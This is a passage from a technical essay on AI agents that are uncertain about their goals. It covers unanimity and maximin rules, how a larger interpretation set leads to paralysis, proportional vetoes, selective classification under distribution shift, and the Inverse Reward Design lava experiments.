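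The size of the set matters so much because a larger set contains many more small groups. Under Wendel's conditions with ten settings, a group of 11 interpretations blocks every adjustment with probability 1/1,024. A set of 20 contains 167,960 groups of 11, and on average about 164 of them block everything, although the groups overlap so heavily that half of all sets of 20 contain none that do. A set of 40 contains about 2.3 billion groups of 11, and on average 2.3 million of them block everything. Removing any one interpretation from a set of 40 is therefore very unlikely to free the agent.

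Checking interpretations two at a time can miss a conflict. Berg and colleagues point out that in two dimensions, any two of three voters can have an option they both accept even though no option is acceptable to all three. Checking pairs is enough when each voter accepts an independent range on each axis, so that the approved set is a box. If every two boxes overlap, all of them share a common point, in any number of dimensions. A designer who writes each interpretation as a list of acceptable ranges, one for each setting, therefore only needs to check pairs for conflicts.

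Helly's theorem also assumes that the agent can choose any point in the space. In one dimension the result holds without this assumption, but in two or more it can fail. Suppose the agent has two settings and can choose only five combinations of them, which lie at the corners of a regular pentagon. Each of five interpretations rejects a different corner and accepts every point in the convex shape formed by the other four. Any four interpretations all accept the corner that the fifth rejects, but no corner suits all five. The centre of the pentagon would suit them all, so the agent is blocked only because it can't choose points inside the pentagon.

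Berg and colleagues also use a version of the theorem for partial agreement. If a fraction a of all groups of d + 1 voters can agree, at least a fraction 1 − (1 − a)^(1/(d+1)) of all voters approve some single platform. When 90 percent of groups can agree, this guarantees a platform with 54 percent approval in two dimensions, but only 19 percent in ten. So agreement in most small groups is weak evidence that the whole set nearly agrees.

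### Behaviour alone excludes nothing

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that observing what people do cannot, on its own, rule out any interpretation, so a designer cannot keep the set small by observation alone. The paper describes a person as a reward function, which gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer can see only the behaviour.

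They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is. For example, someone who drinks coffee every morning may like coffee and choose what she likes, or hate coffee and reliably choose what she hates.

If the interpretation set contains every reward function, then for each action it includes one that gives that action −1 and every other action 1. This causes all three forms of paralysis. The agent cannot leave the default if the default is the benchmark, no action is permissible under any fixed threshold above −1, and all actions tie under maximin. Minimax regret still selects a policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that every policy has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function.

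A preference for simple explanations probably won't exclude the far-fetched one, hating coffee and always choosing it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair of reward function and planner. Reversing both adds almost nothing to that length, because two reversals take only a few instructions. So if a set includes a sensible reward function R because its pair is simple enough, it will probably include −R too. Those two are enough to keep the agent from acting, because any action that beats the default under R does worse than the default under −R.

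The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would consider sensible is more complex than some absurd ones, such as a reward of zero for everything combined with a planner that just reproduces the behaviour. They support this claim with qualitative arguments and call it a conjecture, but the freeze doesn't depend on it.

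They conclude that the designer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation can't supply. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some such assumptions. Even a rule that drops improbable interpretations depends on these assumptions, because without assumptions about the planner, behaviour can't make one reward function more probable than another.

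### Giving each interpretation a limited number of vetoes

A designer could limit the number of vetoes instead of reducing the number of interpretations. If the interpretations can together rule out at most M − 1 of M actions, at least one action always remains, however many interpretations there are and however much they disagree.

Moulin (1981), in *The proportional veto principle*, developed this idea for voting. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, describe his rule, under which a group of k voters out of n can strike out

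⌈M · k/n⌉ − 1

of the M candidates, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A group blocks a candidate if all its members prefer every candidate in some set to that one, and the group has enough strikes to remove everything outside the set. Moulin proved that at least one candidate always remains unblocked. An earlier procedure by Mueller is simpler: each voter makes one proposal, the status quo joins the list, and the voters take turns to strike out whatever they like least until one option is left.

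The table of A, B, C and waiting has three interpretations and four actions, so each interpretation gets one strike. The first strikes B, the second A and the third C, which leaves waiting, the same action that unanimity and maximin selected. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives a similar example, in which three voters each approve two of four candidates and the vetoes leave only the candidate that nobody approves. If an acceptable action must score at least 1, the table matches this example exactly, because A, B and C are each acceptable under two interpretations and waiting is acceptable under none.

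A fifth action, D, changes the outcome.

| Action | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −2 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| D | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one strike each, the interpretations remove B, A and C as before, leaving D and waiting. The unanimity rule would have forbidden D because it is slightly worse than waiting under u₂, but u₂'s only strike was used on A. Moulin's rule for groups also excludes waiting. His formula gives u₁ and u₃ three strikes together. Both rank A and D above waiting, and three strikes are enough to remove every option except A and D. Since A is already removed, only D remains.

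Copies of an interpretation can now change the result, which they couldn't under the unanimity rule. If the set contains u₂ in two wordings, each with its own strike, the second copy strikes D and the agent is back to waiting. If the set contains two copies of u₁ instead, the extra strike removes waiting and the agent has to do D. Making copies share one strike would fix this, but the designer would first have to recognise the copies, which is harder when they differ slightly.

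A rationed veto may also be too weak to prevent a disaster, because an agent can have more ways of doing the same damage than the veto can rule out. With 1,000 actions and ten interpretations, for example, each interpretation can rule out 99 actions on its own. If 300 actions are disastrous under the correct interpretation and the other nine rank those actions highly, 201 of the disastrous actions remain available.

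Adding interpretations makes this worse, because each one's allowance shrinks. Ianovski and Kondratev give an example with five candidates and four voters in which only one candidate survives. When a fifth voter joins, four survive, because no voter can strike out a candidate alone any more. With n interpretations and M actions, striking out an action takes more than n/M interpretations, so with 100 interpretations and ten actions, at least 11 must rule out the same action. In their simulations, where 100 voters ranked ten candidates at random, 58 percent of the candidates survived on average. Under the unanimity rule, 100 independent interpretations would almost certainly have ruled out every action.

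Halpern and colleagues propose giving more weight to voters who approve more candidates. Their best scoring rule guarantees, for any share s, that if more than a fraction 1 − s of the voters each approve at least a fraction s of the candidates, at least one of those voters approves the winner. Applied to interpretations, such a rule would give no weight to the literal reading of "diamond", which approves nothing. The guarantee is modest, since a single approval from the group satisfies it. Giving strict interpretations less weight could also be a mistake, because an interpretation may be strict when the situation is in fact dangerous.

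A more promising way to handle many similar disasters is to ration vetoes by probability instead of by counting actions. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups that want a statement all their members can accept, chosen from the endless supply a language model can write. A group with 30 percent of the voters can veto roughly 30 percent of the statements, measured by how likely the model is to produce them. In the paper's example, a model writes a neutral summary 99 percent of the time and occasionally insults a minority. The insults are so improbable in total that even a small minority can block all of them, however many versions exist. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) similarly extends Moulin's rule to an infinite range of policies judged by several agents, and measures the policies by volume.

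The result then depends on the distribution, which Chooi and colleagues say has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. For a cautious agent, one candidate is the distribution of random behaviour, which Marklund and colleagues found to be safe. If disasters made up less than 1 percent of that distribution, an interpretation with slightly more than 1 percent of the vetoes could block them all. But useful actions would also be rare in it, so the agent would have to search hard for one among the actions that weren't vetoed. If the designer instead used the distribution of plans that a highly capable agent would propose, disasters could make up a much larger share, and the vetoes could again run out before blocking them all.

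## Situations far from those in which the goal was set

Interpretations of a goal usually agree about the situations its designer had in mind, but they disagree more as the agent moves further from those situations. The designer can steer the agent away from unfamiliar situations, or let it enter them but act only where the interpretations still agree.

### A penalty on strange situations

Stuart Armstrong recommends avoiding such situations in his essay *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019). By distance he means moral distance, and he remarks that ancient China is further from us than Star Wars is. In a distant situation, ideas that normally go together no longer do. One of his examples is a race of beings created to enjoy servitude. They would be willing slaves, and because "willing" and "slave" fit badly together, it is unclear how much of our objection to slavery still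 applies. Some of our preferences would not change, such as not wanting to be slaves ourselves.

Once such servants exist, Armstrong sees no point in freeing them, but he finds it harder to decide whether to change their preferences by force, or whether subtler manipulation would be any better. He concludes that we shouldn't create the situation in the first place: robots without consciousness are better than willing slaves, and meat grown in a vat is better than livestock bred to want to be eaten. His rule automatically penalizes any situation in which the usual associations of a strong preference no longer hold.

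Penalizing situations far from those in which the goal was set is weaker than vetoing them, because other considerations can outweigh the penalty. Armstrong says that such situations count as bad "initially at least", and gives the example of sexuality, whose older associations no longer hold, in ways that people may endorse on reflection. He accepts that the rule partly overrides the person whose preferences the agent is supposed to serve and adds an explicit bias towards the status quo. He thinks the bias is justified because prudence is better than recklessness when defining values.

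One commenter worried that, taken to an extreme, the rule would allow only Pareto improvements, meaning changes that involve no loss on any value, and would block changes with larger overall gains. That would amount to the unanimity rule with the status quo as its benchmark. Armstrong replied that the rule locks in our present values, not the present state of the world. Once the values are settled, the agent can still accept a loss on one for a larger gain on another. This answers the worry for his own project, which combines a person's preferences into one utility function and so fixes how much each value counts against the others. An agent that applies the unanimity rule to rival interpretations has no fixed rate for trading a loss under one interpretation against a gain under another.

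Another commenter argued that the penalty follows from ordinary maximisation. A capable agent brings about whichever situation it scores highest, so it will bring about one it badly overrates, whereas underrating one only makes it miss an opportunity. Suppose an agent compares 900 familiar situations with 100 distant ones, all with a true value of 0. Its estimates have normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 1 for the familiar situations and 3 for the distant ones. The highest-scoring familiar situation will typically score about 3.2 and the highest-scoring distant one about 7.5, so the agent will almost always choose a distant one. A penalty of about 4 points on distant situations would make the agent equally likely to choose either kind.

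The penalty works by keeping the agent close to the situations in which its goal was set, so it can't help when no familiar option is left. For example, an agent that discovers nuclear physics can't go back to a world without nuclei. If every available situation is equally distant, they all get the same penalty, so their ranking doesn't change and the penalty gives no protection. If the agent also requires a minimum score, the penalty may push every option below it and leave no permissible option.

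### How much disagreement a set can bear

Plaut gives an example in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* of how a change in situation can make interpretations of a goal disagree. A robot learns to make coffee on a work surface that is always clear. If a vase later appears there, breaking it could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data are compatible with all three. Nothing the robot could do while the surface was clear would have revealed which was correct.

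We can extend the example to see how much interpretations can disagree before a cautious robot is unable to act. Suppose the surface now holds ten kinds of unfamiliar object. A reference interpretation ignores them all. Each of ten other interpretations forbids breaking a different kind and otherwise agrees with the reference. Of the robot's 1,000 possible movements, the reference allows the 300 that produce coffee. If each kind of object is in the way of 10 movements, the ten interpretations together rule out at most 100, so at least 200 movements are acceptable under all the interpretations.

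In general, if a reference interpretation accepts a share a of the actions, and each of n others disagrees with it on at most a share δ, then the share that all of them accept is at least

a − nδ.

With a = 0.3 and n = 10, this guarantees 20 percent of the actions when δ = 0.01 and none when δ = 0.03. Shift raises δ because more movements break something as the surface fills up, much as each extra cell in the corridor moved the outer targets further apart. Shift can also lower a, if fewer of the robot's movements produce coffee.

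The bound shows only when paralysis is possible. Paralysis may still not occur, depending on whether the interpretations rule out the same actions. The table below assumes that every disagreement is about one of the 300 movements that the reference allows.

| Where the objects stand | Movements left if δ = 0.01 | Movements left if δ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| All in the way of the same movements | 290 | 270 |
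| Each in the way of a random selection | about 214 | about 105 |
| Each in the way of different movements | 200 | 0 |

A designer who wants to rule out paralysis in advance has to keep nδ below a. With a = 0.3, each of ten interpretations may disagree with the reference on just under 3 percent of actions, but each of a hundred on only just under 0.3 percent. (If the default is the benchmark, these shares should leave it out, because the default always passes.)

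### Deciding only where all hypotheses agree

The designer can't easily measure δ in advance, because it depends on situations that nobody has seen yet. Learning theorists have studied a similar problem for classifiers, which learn from labelled examples how to sort cases into categories. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) consider a classifier that must never make a mistake but may abstain. It starts with a set of hypotheses, keeps those that label every past example correctly, and decides a new case only if they all agree on it. It never makes a mistake as long as the correct hypothesis is in the starting set and the examples contain no wrong labels.

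They prove that no other rule with the same guarantee decides more cases. If a rule decides a case on which two surviving hypotheses differ, it contradicts one of them, and that one may be correct. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) gives the resulting coverage, the share of cases decided, as 1 minus the probability of the region where surviving hypotheses disagree. If n hypotheses each differ from a reference on at most a share δ of cases, that region has probability at most nδ, which is the bound above with a = 1.

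Coverage stays high when the hypotheses are few and the examples many. For N hypotheses and m examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that, with 95 percent confidence, the classifier abstains on at most a share

(0.69 · N + 3) / m

of new cases. With 1,000 examples, this is 7 percent for 100 hypotheses, but 70 percent for 1,000. An ordinary learner picks any surviving hypothesis and always decides. The standard limit on its error rate has ln N in place of 0.69 · N, which gives less than 1 percent in both cases.

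The limit has to depend on N, because the paper also constructs a problem that matches it up to a constant factor. In that problem, each hypothesis labels a different case as positive and all others as negative. A negative example therefore eliminates only one hypothesis, and each remaining hypothesis blocks a decision on the case it labels as positive, much as happened with actions A, B and C.

With infinitely many hypotheses, coverage can be zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the cases on two arcs that curve towards each other, like the brackets in ")(", and the hypotheses are all the straight lines that might separate the arcs. Between any two neighbouring examples, the arc bulges past the straight segment that joins them. For any new case on that bulge, some line labels every example correctly but puts the new case on the wrong side. The classifier therefore abstains on every new case, however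 many examples it has seen.

Yet the surviving lines hardly differ. El-Yaniv and Wiener cite a standard result that, after 10,000 examples, every surviving line is wrong on less than 1 percent of cases, with 95 percent confidence. In terms of the bound, δ is tiny but n is infinite, and the lines' small disagreements together cover every case. The arcs are an unusually bad arrangement. If the cases instead come from a mixture of finitely many bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, a small subset of the examples determines which lines survive, and the share of undecided cases shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate.

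### New cases unlike the old ones

El-Yaniv and Wiener assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, drop this assumption. One of their examples is a classifier trained on lung scans made before 2019 and then applied to scans of patients with COVID-19. Their algorithm, Rejectron, uses labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled ones from the new.

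1. Train a classifier on the old examples.
2. Look for a rival that agrees with it on all the old examples but disagrees on more than a share ε of the new ones it still decides.
3. Abstain from now on wherever the two disagree, and look for another rival. Stop when there are none left.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the new examples, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. A few rivals can therefore replace an infinite set if the designer tolerates a small error rate. With straight lines in a plane and a million examples of each kind, the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues guarantees with 95 percent confidence that the classifier misclassifies at most 3.7 percent of new cases and abstains on at most 1.9 percent of old ones.

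The theorem doesn't limit how often the classifier abstains on new cases. Goldwasser and colleagues prove only that

abstention on new cases ≤ abstention on old cases + total variation distance.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If half of the new cases are of a kind that never occurred before and the other half are distributed as before, the distance is 0.5, and the classifier may abstain on up to 52 percent of new cases. At a distance of 1, the inequality allows it to abstain on all of them. Like a − nδ, this is a worst-case bound that may not be reached.

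Goldwasser and colleagues measured actual abstention rates on handwritten letters, though for a method called SelectiveNet, which learns when to abstain instead of searching for rivals. After training on lower-case letters, it abstained on 21 percent of lower-case letters and on 46 percent of an even mixture of lower and upper case, which implies that it abstained on about 71 percent of the upper-case ones. It misclassified fewer than 1 percent of the letters on which it did not abstain.

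In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) extend the approach to an agent that imitates an expert over many steps. The agent stops as soon as any of a set of "validators", which are other policies that fit the expert's past behaviour, would act differently. They prove that with 20 validators, suitably chosen at random, the agent on average stops too late on at most 5 percent of the sampled journeys, whichever surviving policy is the expert's. This guarantee doesn't depend on how long the journeys are or how many policies survive. It follows from symmetry, because if the expert's policy and the 20 validators are all drawn in the same way, each of the 21 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the agent.

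Like Rejectron, this allows a small risk of error in return for consulting few hypotheses. But Goel and colleagues count penalties only until the agent stops, and ignore the rest of the journey. An agent that stops at once in every new environment satisfies their safety condition there. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) does penalize each abstention. It shows that a classifier can do almost as well as if it had abstained on exactly the cases an adversary had altered.

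### What carries over to goals

El-Yaniv and Wiener's optimality result applies directly to agents. If any interpretation in the set might be correct, and the agent must never take an action that the correct one rejects, no rule can permit more actions than the unanimity rule does. An agent has one advantage over a classifier, because it can look for another action when interpretations disagree, whereas a classifier has to abstain as soon as two hypotheses label a case differently. The interpretations may disagree about which movement of the coffee robot is best and still all accept the same 200 movements.

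Learning is harder for the agent than for a classifier. Labelled examples eliminate some of a classifier's hypotheses, so those that remain disagree less. For goals, the closest thing to a label is what people do, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone eliminates no interpretation. The theorems also assume that one correct labelling exists and stays the same. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their model doesn't cover cases in which the correct labels change, for example because a law changes. With goals, there may be no correct label to find. The diamond agent's programmers, for example, had never formed a view on carbon-14.

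A new world model causes a more basic difficulty. Goldwasser and colleagues compare two distributions over the same cases, and the two environments of Goel and colleagues share their states, actions and costs. But an agent that moves from classical to quantum physics gets new states, none of which occur in the old model. Taken literally, the total variation distance is then 1, and the inequality holds even if the agent abstains in every case. The designer can first translate new states into old ones, as de Blanc's map φ does, and then measure the distance. But a different translation would give a different distance, so a designer who is unsure of the translation is also unsure of the size of the shift.

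Khosravani (2026) encounters a mild form of this problem in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*. His classifier represents each case as a point in space and assumes that the score of each label changes by at most L per unit of distance. An example that supports its label by a margin of at least s still supports it at distance r by at least s − L · r, so its support is guaranteed only up to a distance of s/L. The classifier assigns a label only if the nearby examples leave one possible label. Khosravani notes that if the representation changes, all these distances must be recalculated. He also warns that his guarantees concern agreement among the hypotheses, and that agreement implies correctness only under further conditions. The same is true of interpretations. If the correct one is missing from the set, an action may be acceptable under all the others but unacceptable under the correct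 one.

### Acting near home and abstaining far away

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) also makes caution depend on distance, but its agent can learn from the results of its actions. In each of T rounds, the agent meets a situation, represented as a point with k coordinates, and either acts or abstains. The payoff is always 0 for abstaining and at most 1 for acting, with no limit on how much acting can lose. The origin represents the most familiar situation, where acting is certain to be better than abstaining, and distance from the origin measures unfamiliarity. The payoff from acting changes by at most L per unit of distance. The agent sees a payoff, with some noise, only when it acts, so it can't learn by abstaining.

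Suppose acting has a payoff of 1 at the origin. This fits equally well with a payoff function that stays at 1 everywhere and one that falls by L per unit of distance from the origin. Acting is worthwhile under both functions up to a distance of 1/L, but only under the first beyond it. If we treat the functions as two interpretations of the goal, an agent that followed the unanimity rule would at first act only within that distance.

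Liaw and Plaut use this pair to prove that caution has limits. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how far its payoff falls short of the better choice's, added up over all rounds. Suppose every situation lies at distance T. If the payoff falls with distance, a single trial adds L · T − 1 to the regret. If the payoff stays at 1, never acting adds 1 per round, or T in total. One trial can therefore add about as much regret as never acting, and no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. They also prove that some caution is necessary. If very distant situations are so common that the average distance is infinite, there is a payoff function for which any agent that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret.

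Their algorithm acts near the origin and abstains far away:

1. Abstain in any situation further than about ln T from the origin.
2. Divide the region within that distance into small cubes, and keep the average payoff from acting in each.
3. Act in a cube unless its average is below zero even after adding a margin for noise and for variation within the cube. Once that happens, abstain there permanently.

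Within the trusted region, the agent's behavior resembles the rule that forbids an action only by unanimous agreement. The agent keeps acting in the cube until the evidence shows, with high confidence, that acting there isn't worthwhile. It can take this risk because a single action there loses at most about L · ln T, which is 13 for L = 1 and 500,000 rounds. Outside the region, the agent abstains even without evidence that acting would be harmful.

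If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of the order of

(L + σ²) · T^((k+1)/(k+2)) · (ln T)^(k+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise. The first term is the price of learning inside the region and the second is the price of abstaining outside it. Both grow more slowly than T, so average regret per round goes to zero, but this can take very long. Ignoring the logarithms, halving the first term's contribution per round takes 8 times as many rounds with one coordinate and 4,096 times as many with ten.

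The second term depends on how often the agent meets distant situations. Liaw and Plaut ran simulations with one coordinate and up to 500,000 rounds, drawing situations from either a Gaussian distribution with variance 5 or a Cauchy distribution. Under the Gaussian, situations almost never fall beyond ln T, where T is the number of rounds. Under the Cauchy, about 5 percent do when T is 500,000, and the agent abstains in all of them, even if acting would always have given a payoff of 1. When the payoff fell with distance, a standard learning algorithm without this caution did well in the Gaussian case and disastrously in the Cauchy case. The cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations of distribution and payoff function.

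An agent that is unsure of its goal lacks the feedback that this method needs. When the coffee robot breaks the vase, it sees the pieces but receives no payoff, so it can't tell which interpretation was right. Without payoffs, the algorithm would never mark a cube as harmful and would keep acting throughout the trusted region. The region's size would also be hard to justify, since it grows with T on the assumption that later gains will make up for early losses. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model every loss becomes tolerable if T is large enough, which is not true of irreparable harm.

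The agent must also recognise how far it is from familiar situations. Plaut describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learns to collect a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent runs past it to the wall. He and his colleagues tried several ways of detecting the change so that the agent could hand control to a mentor. Some established detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than handing over control at random. Plaut suggests that moving a small yellow object is a subtler change than researchers usually use to test such detectors. But it is a large change for the agent's goal, because "reach the coin" and "reach the wall" now require different actions.

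## A robot that meets lava its designer never mentioned

The agent in CoinRun had no way of knowing that its training levels didn't distinguish the coin from the wall. A robot with a record of the world its designer had in mind can find such gaps itself. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) built a cautious planner on this idea in *Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that scores each place the robot passes through, but she has only dirt and grass in mind, and the robot then encounters lava.

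### Any weight on lava fits a world without lava

Alice's reward function is a list of weights w, one for each kind of terrain. A route's score is the number of cells of each kind multiplied by the weight for that kind:

w · φ = w(target) · target cells + w(dirt) · dirt cells + w(grass) · grass cells + w(lava) · lava cells.

On a map without lava, the last term is always zero. Alice would have seen the same behaviour whether she gave lava a weight of 0, −100 or +100, so the weight she wrote down is not evidence of what she wants.

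Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot treat her list as evidence about the true weights. They assume that Alice is more likely to write a list if it leads to behaviour on the training map that is good by the true weights. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's posterior, its probabilities for the true weights after seeing the list:

P(w | Alice's list) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z(w).

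P(w) is the robot's prior, φ̃ is the average count of each terrain when the robot follows Alice's list on the training map, and β measures how good a designer she is. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the lists she could have written. Calculating Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible list, so the researchers approximate it by using a sample of lists or by summing over routes.

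Every lava count in this formula is zero, so w(lava) cancels. If the prior treats lava as unrelated to the other terrains, the posterior for lava's weight equals the prior, however good a designer Alice is. The robot makes the kind of assumption about its designer that Armstrong and Mindermann found necessary, so it can learn about dirt and grass, but not about lava.

To choose a route, the robot draws a sample of weight lists from the posterior and applies maximin with the sample as its interpretation set. A larger sample makes the robot more cautious, even though its beliefs haven't changed. If lava's weight is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the lowest weight in a sample of 10 is −0.82 on average, and the lowest in a sample of 100 is −0.98. Hadfield-Menell (2021) notes in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that the worst of a sample approximates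 a low percentile of the robot's distribution. In this example, it is about the 9th percentile for a sample of 10 and the 1st for a sample of 100.

### The Lavaland experiments

The researchers tested the method on grid maps in which the robot moves in four directions. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test map was 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. The ratio of dirt to grass stayed the same, and the total variation distance between the two maps' distributions of cell types was only 0.05.

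In two simple versions, the robot could identify each terrain directly. In the first, Alice's training map lacked lava. In the second, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. Weights that rely on either sensor, or on both, fit the training map equally well. Under the worst of these weights, the lava cell counts only as grass, so the cautious robot heads for a cell that both sensors register as the target.

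In two harder versions, the robot had no indicator for any terrain and instead saw 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a different bell-shaped distribution for each terrain. Alice wanted a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She used 1,000 examples of these terrains either to fit a linear formula that predicted the reward from the 50 numbers, or to train a classifier that assigned every cell to one of the three known terrains.

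Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. In the simple versions the cautious robot did so less often than one that took Alice's list literally, and the linear formula gave much the same pattern. With the classifier, every method did much worse. A map has several lava cells, and the classifier had a good chance of labelling at least one of them as the target, which then attracted the literal robot. The cautious robot also suffered, because it had to infer its uncertainty from terrain that the classifier had already sorted. (The chart of lava-entry rates has a scale up to 40 percent for the simple versions and up to 80 percent for the harder ones.)

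The robot loses little by avoiding lava when it covers 5 percent of the map. On a large map where each cell is lava independently of the others, a robot that moves in four directions can usually find a lava-free way across until lava covers about 41 percent of the cells. Above that share, such routes almost never exist. The exact figure would differ in Lavaland, where similar cells cluster, but enough lava would still force the robot to choose between crossing it and giving up on the target. Its choice would then depend on which outcome has a score of zero, a seemingly trivial detail.

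### Whatever has a score of zero tends to win

In an appendix, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that worst-case planning depends on where each reward function's zero point is set. Suppose one reward function gives action 1 a value of 3, another gives it a value of 1, and both give action 2 a value of 2. We can subtract a constant from each function so that an action we choose scores zero under both.

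| Zero point | Action 1 | Action 2 | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | Action 2 |
| Action 2 scores zero | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | Action 2 |
| Action 1 scores zero | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | Action 1 |

The subtraction doesn't change what either reward function prefers, or how the actions rank on average. It changes only the comparison between the two scales, which maximin relies on. If c is the reference action, the rule becomes

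choose the a that makes minᵢ [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(c)] as large as possible.

The reference, c, scores 0 under every interpretation, so another action's worst score can be above 0 only if that action scores higher than c under every interpretation. Ties aside, maximin with c as its zero point therefore keeps to c in the same cases as the unanimity rule with c as its benchmark.

Maximin's choice of waiting in the earlier table of A, B, C and waiting may therefore not reflect caution, because waiting was the reference and had a 0 in every column. If we make A the reference instead, B scores −9, 8 and 1, C scores −3, 7 and −4, and waiting scores −8, 2 and −3. Each has a negative worst score, while A has a 0 in every column, so maximin picks A. The three interpretations never agree that one action is better than another, so maximin picks whichever of the four the designer makes the reference.

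A designer therefore needs a reason for choosing a reference, and the appendix compares three candidates.

- **The initial state.** If the starting cell scores zero under every list of weights, the robot stays where it is, or tries to, when the lists disagree strongly. The researchers consider this desirable. It is frozen paralysis by design, and it relies on arguments for favouring the present state.
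- **The training map.** If the average terrain counts from training score zero, the robot tries to match the mix of terrain it would have met there. Its default is familiar behaviour instead of standing still.
- **The other available routes.** Here the robot subtracts from each score the logarithm of the sum of exp(score) over all routes. This is close to the best score available under that list, so the rule resembles minimax regret. In the table of A, B, C and waiting, it gives worst scores of about −8.3, −9.0, −5.3 and −8.0, and picks C, as minimax regret did.

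In a preliminary comparison on the two simple versions, the training map worked best as the reference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the training and test maps were similar, so the robot could usually find a route much like those in training. They expected the right choice of reference to depend on the situation. A lava barrier across the whole map would remove the familiar routes that made the training map work.

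### One worst case per route or one per step

The appendix also compares two ways of taking the minimum. The robot can score a whole route under each list of weights and keep the lowest total, or it can take the lowest score separately at each step and add those scores up.

Suppose a route crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, both unfamiliar, and standing still scores 0.

| | Lava | Ice | Whole route |
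|---|---|---|---|
| First interpretation | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Second interpretation | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Worst at each step | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If the robot picks one worst-case interpretation for the whole route, it goes, because the route scores 1 under both interpretations. If it picks a new worst case at each step, the route scores −2 and the robot stays. The unanimity rule would have allowed the route, which scores higher than standing still under both interpretations. The per-step rule blocks it by combining the first interpretation's score for ice with the second's score for lava, although neither interpretation gives both a bad score.

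In effect, the per-step rule adds every such combination to the interpretation set. Ten weight lists and four kinds of terrain give 10,000 combinations. The sum of the worst steps never exceeds the worst total, so the per-step rule is at least as pessimistic about a given route as a rule that uses the worst total.

Yet choosing a new worst case at each step did substantially better in Lavaland, and it made the biggest difference of all the choices that the researchers compared in the appendix. They suggest that this was due to sampling. With one worst case per route, a single sampled list has to give a bad weight to every kind of terrain that needs one, whereas with a new worst case at each step, different lists can supply those weights. Suppose there are five unfamiliar terrains and each list gives each of them a bad weight with probability 1/2, independently. With ten lists, the chance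 that at least one list has bad weights for all five terrains is 27 percent, but the chance that all five terrains have a bad weight in at least one list each is 99.5 percent. The extra pessimism made up for a small sample, so its advantage might shrink with a larger one.

The per-step rule is also easier to plan with, because the robot can give each cell its worst score once and then use any ordinary planning method. The worst total for a route can't always be split into separate scores for its cells.

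Recent work uses both versions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies planners that face one worst case for the whole plan. In one of its examples, the best plan chooses an action at random with probability 1/2, like the coin in the corridor. In another, the best plan depends on the starting state. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) instead takes the worst expected reward separately for each state and action. Tossing a coin then doesn't help, because each action's worst score is the same however the agent chooses between them. In the corridor, cells 4 and 5 would tie again.

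### Gold looks the same as lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot also avoids unfamiliar things that may be good, such as "a giant pot of gold". If the training map contains no gold, its weight cancels from the posterior just as lava's does. Even if the robot's prior gave gold a 99 percent chance of being valuable, a single sampled weight that treats gold as bad could keep the robot away. They expected the main solution to be asking the designer follow-up questions. They also warn that the set of reward functions the robot considers must include the true one, at least approximately. If the robot saw terrains only as colour values, for example, probably no list of weights for red, green and blue would match what Alice wants.

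A second demonstration can sometimes stop one interpretation from blocking every action. In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) have the agent watch an expert instead of using a posterior. The interpretation set contains every reward function under which the expert's behaviour is within ε of optimal, and the agent applies maximin over this set.

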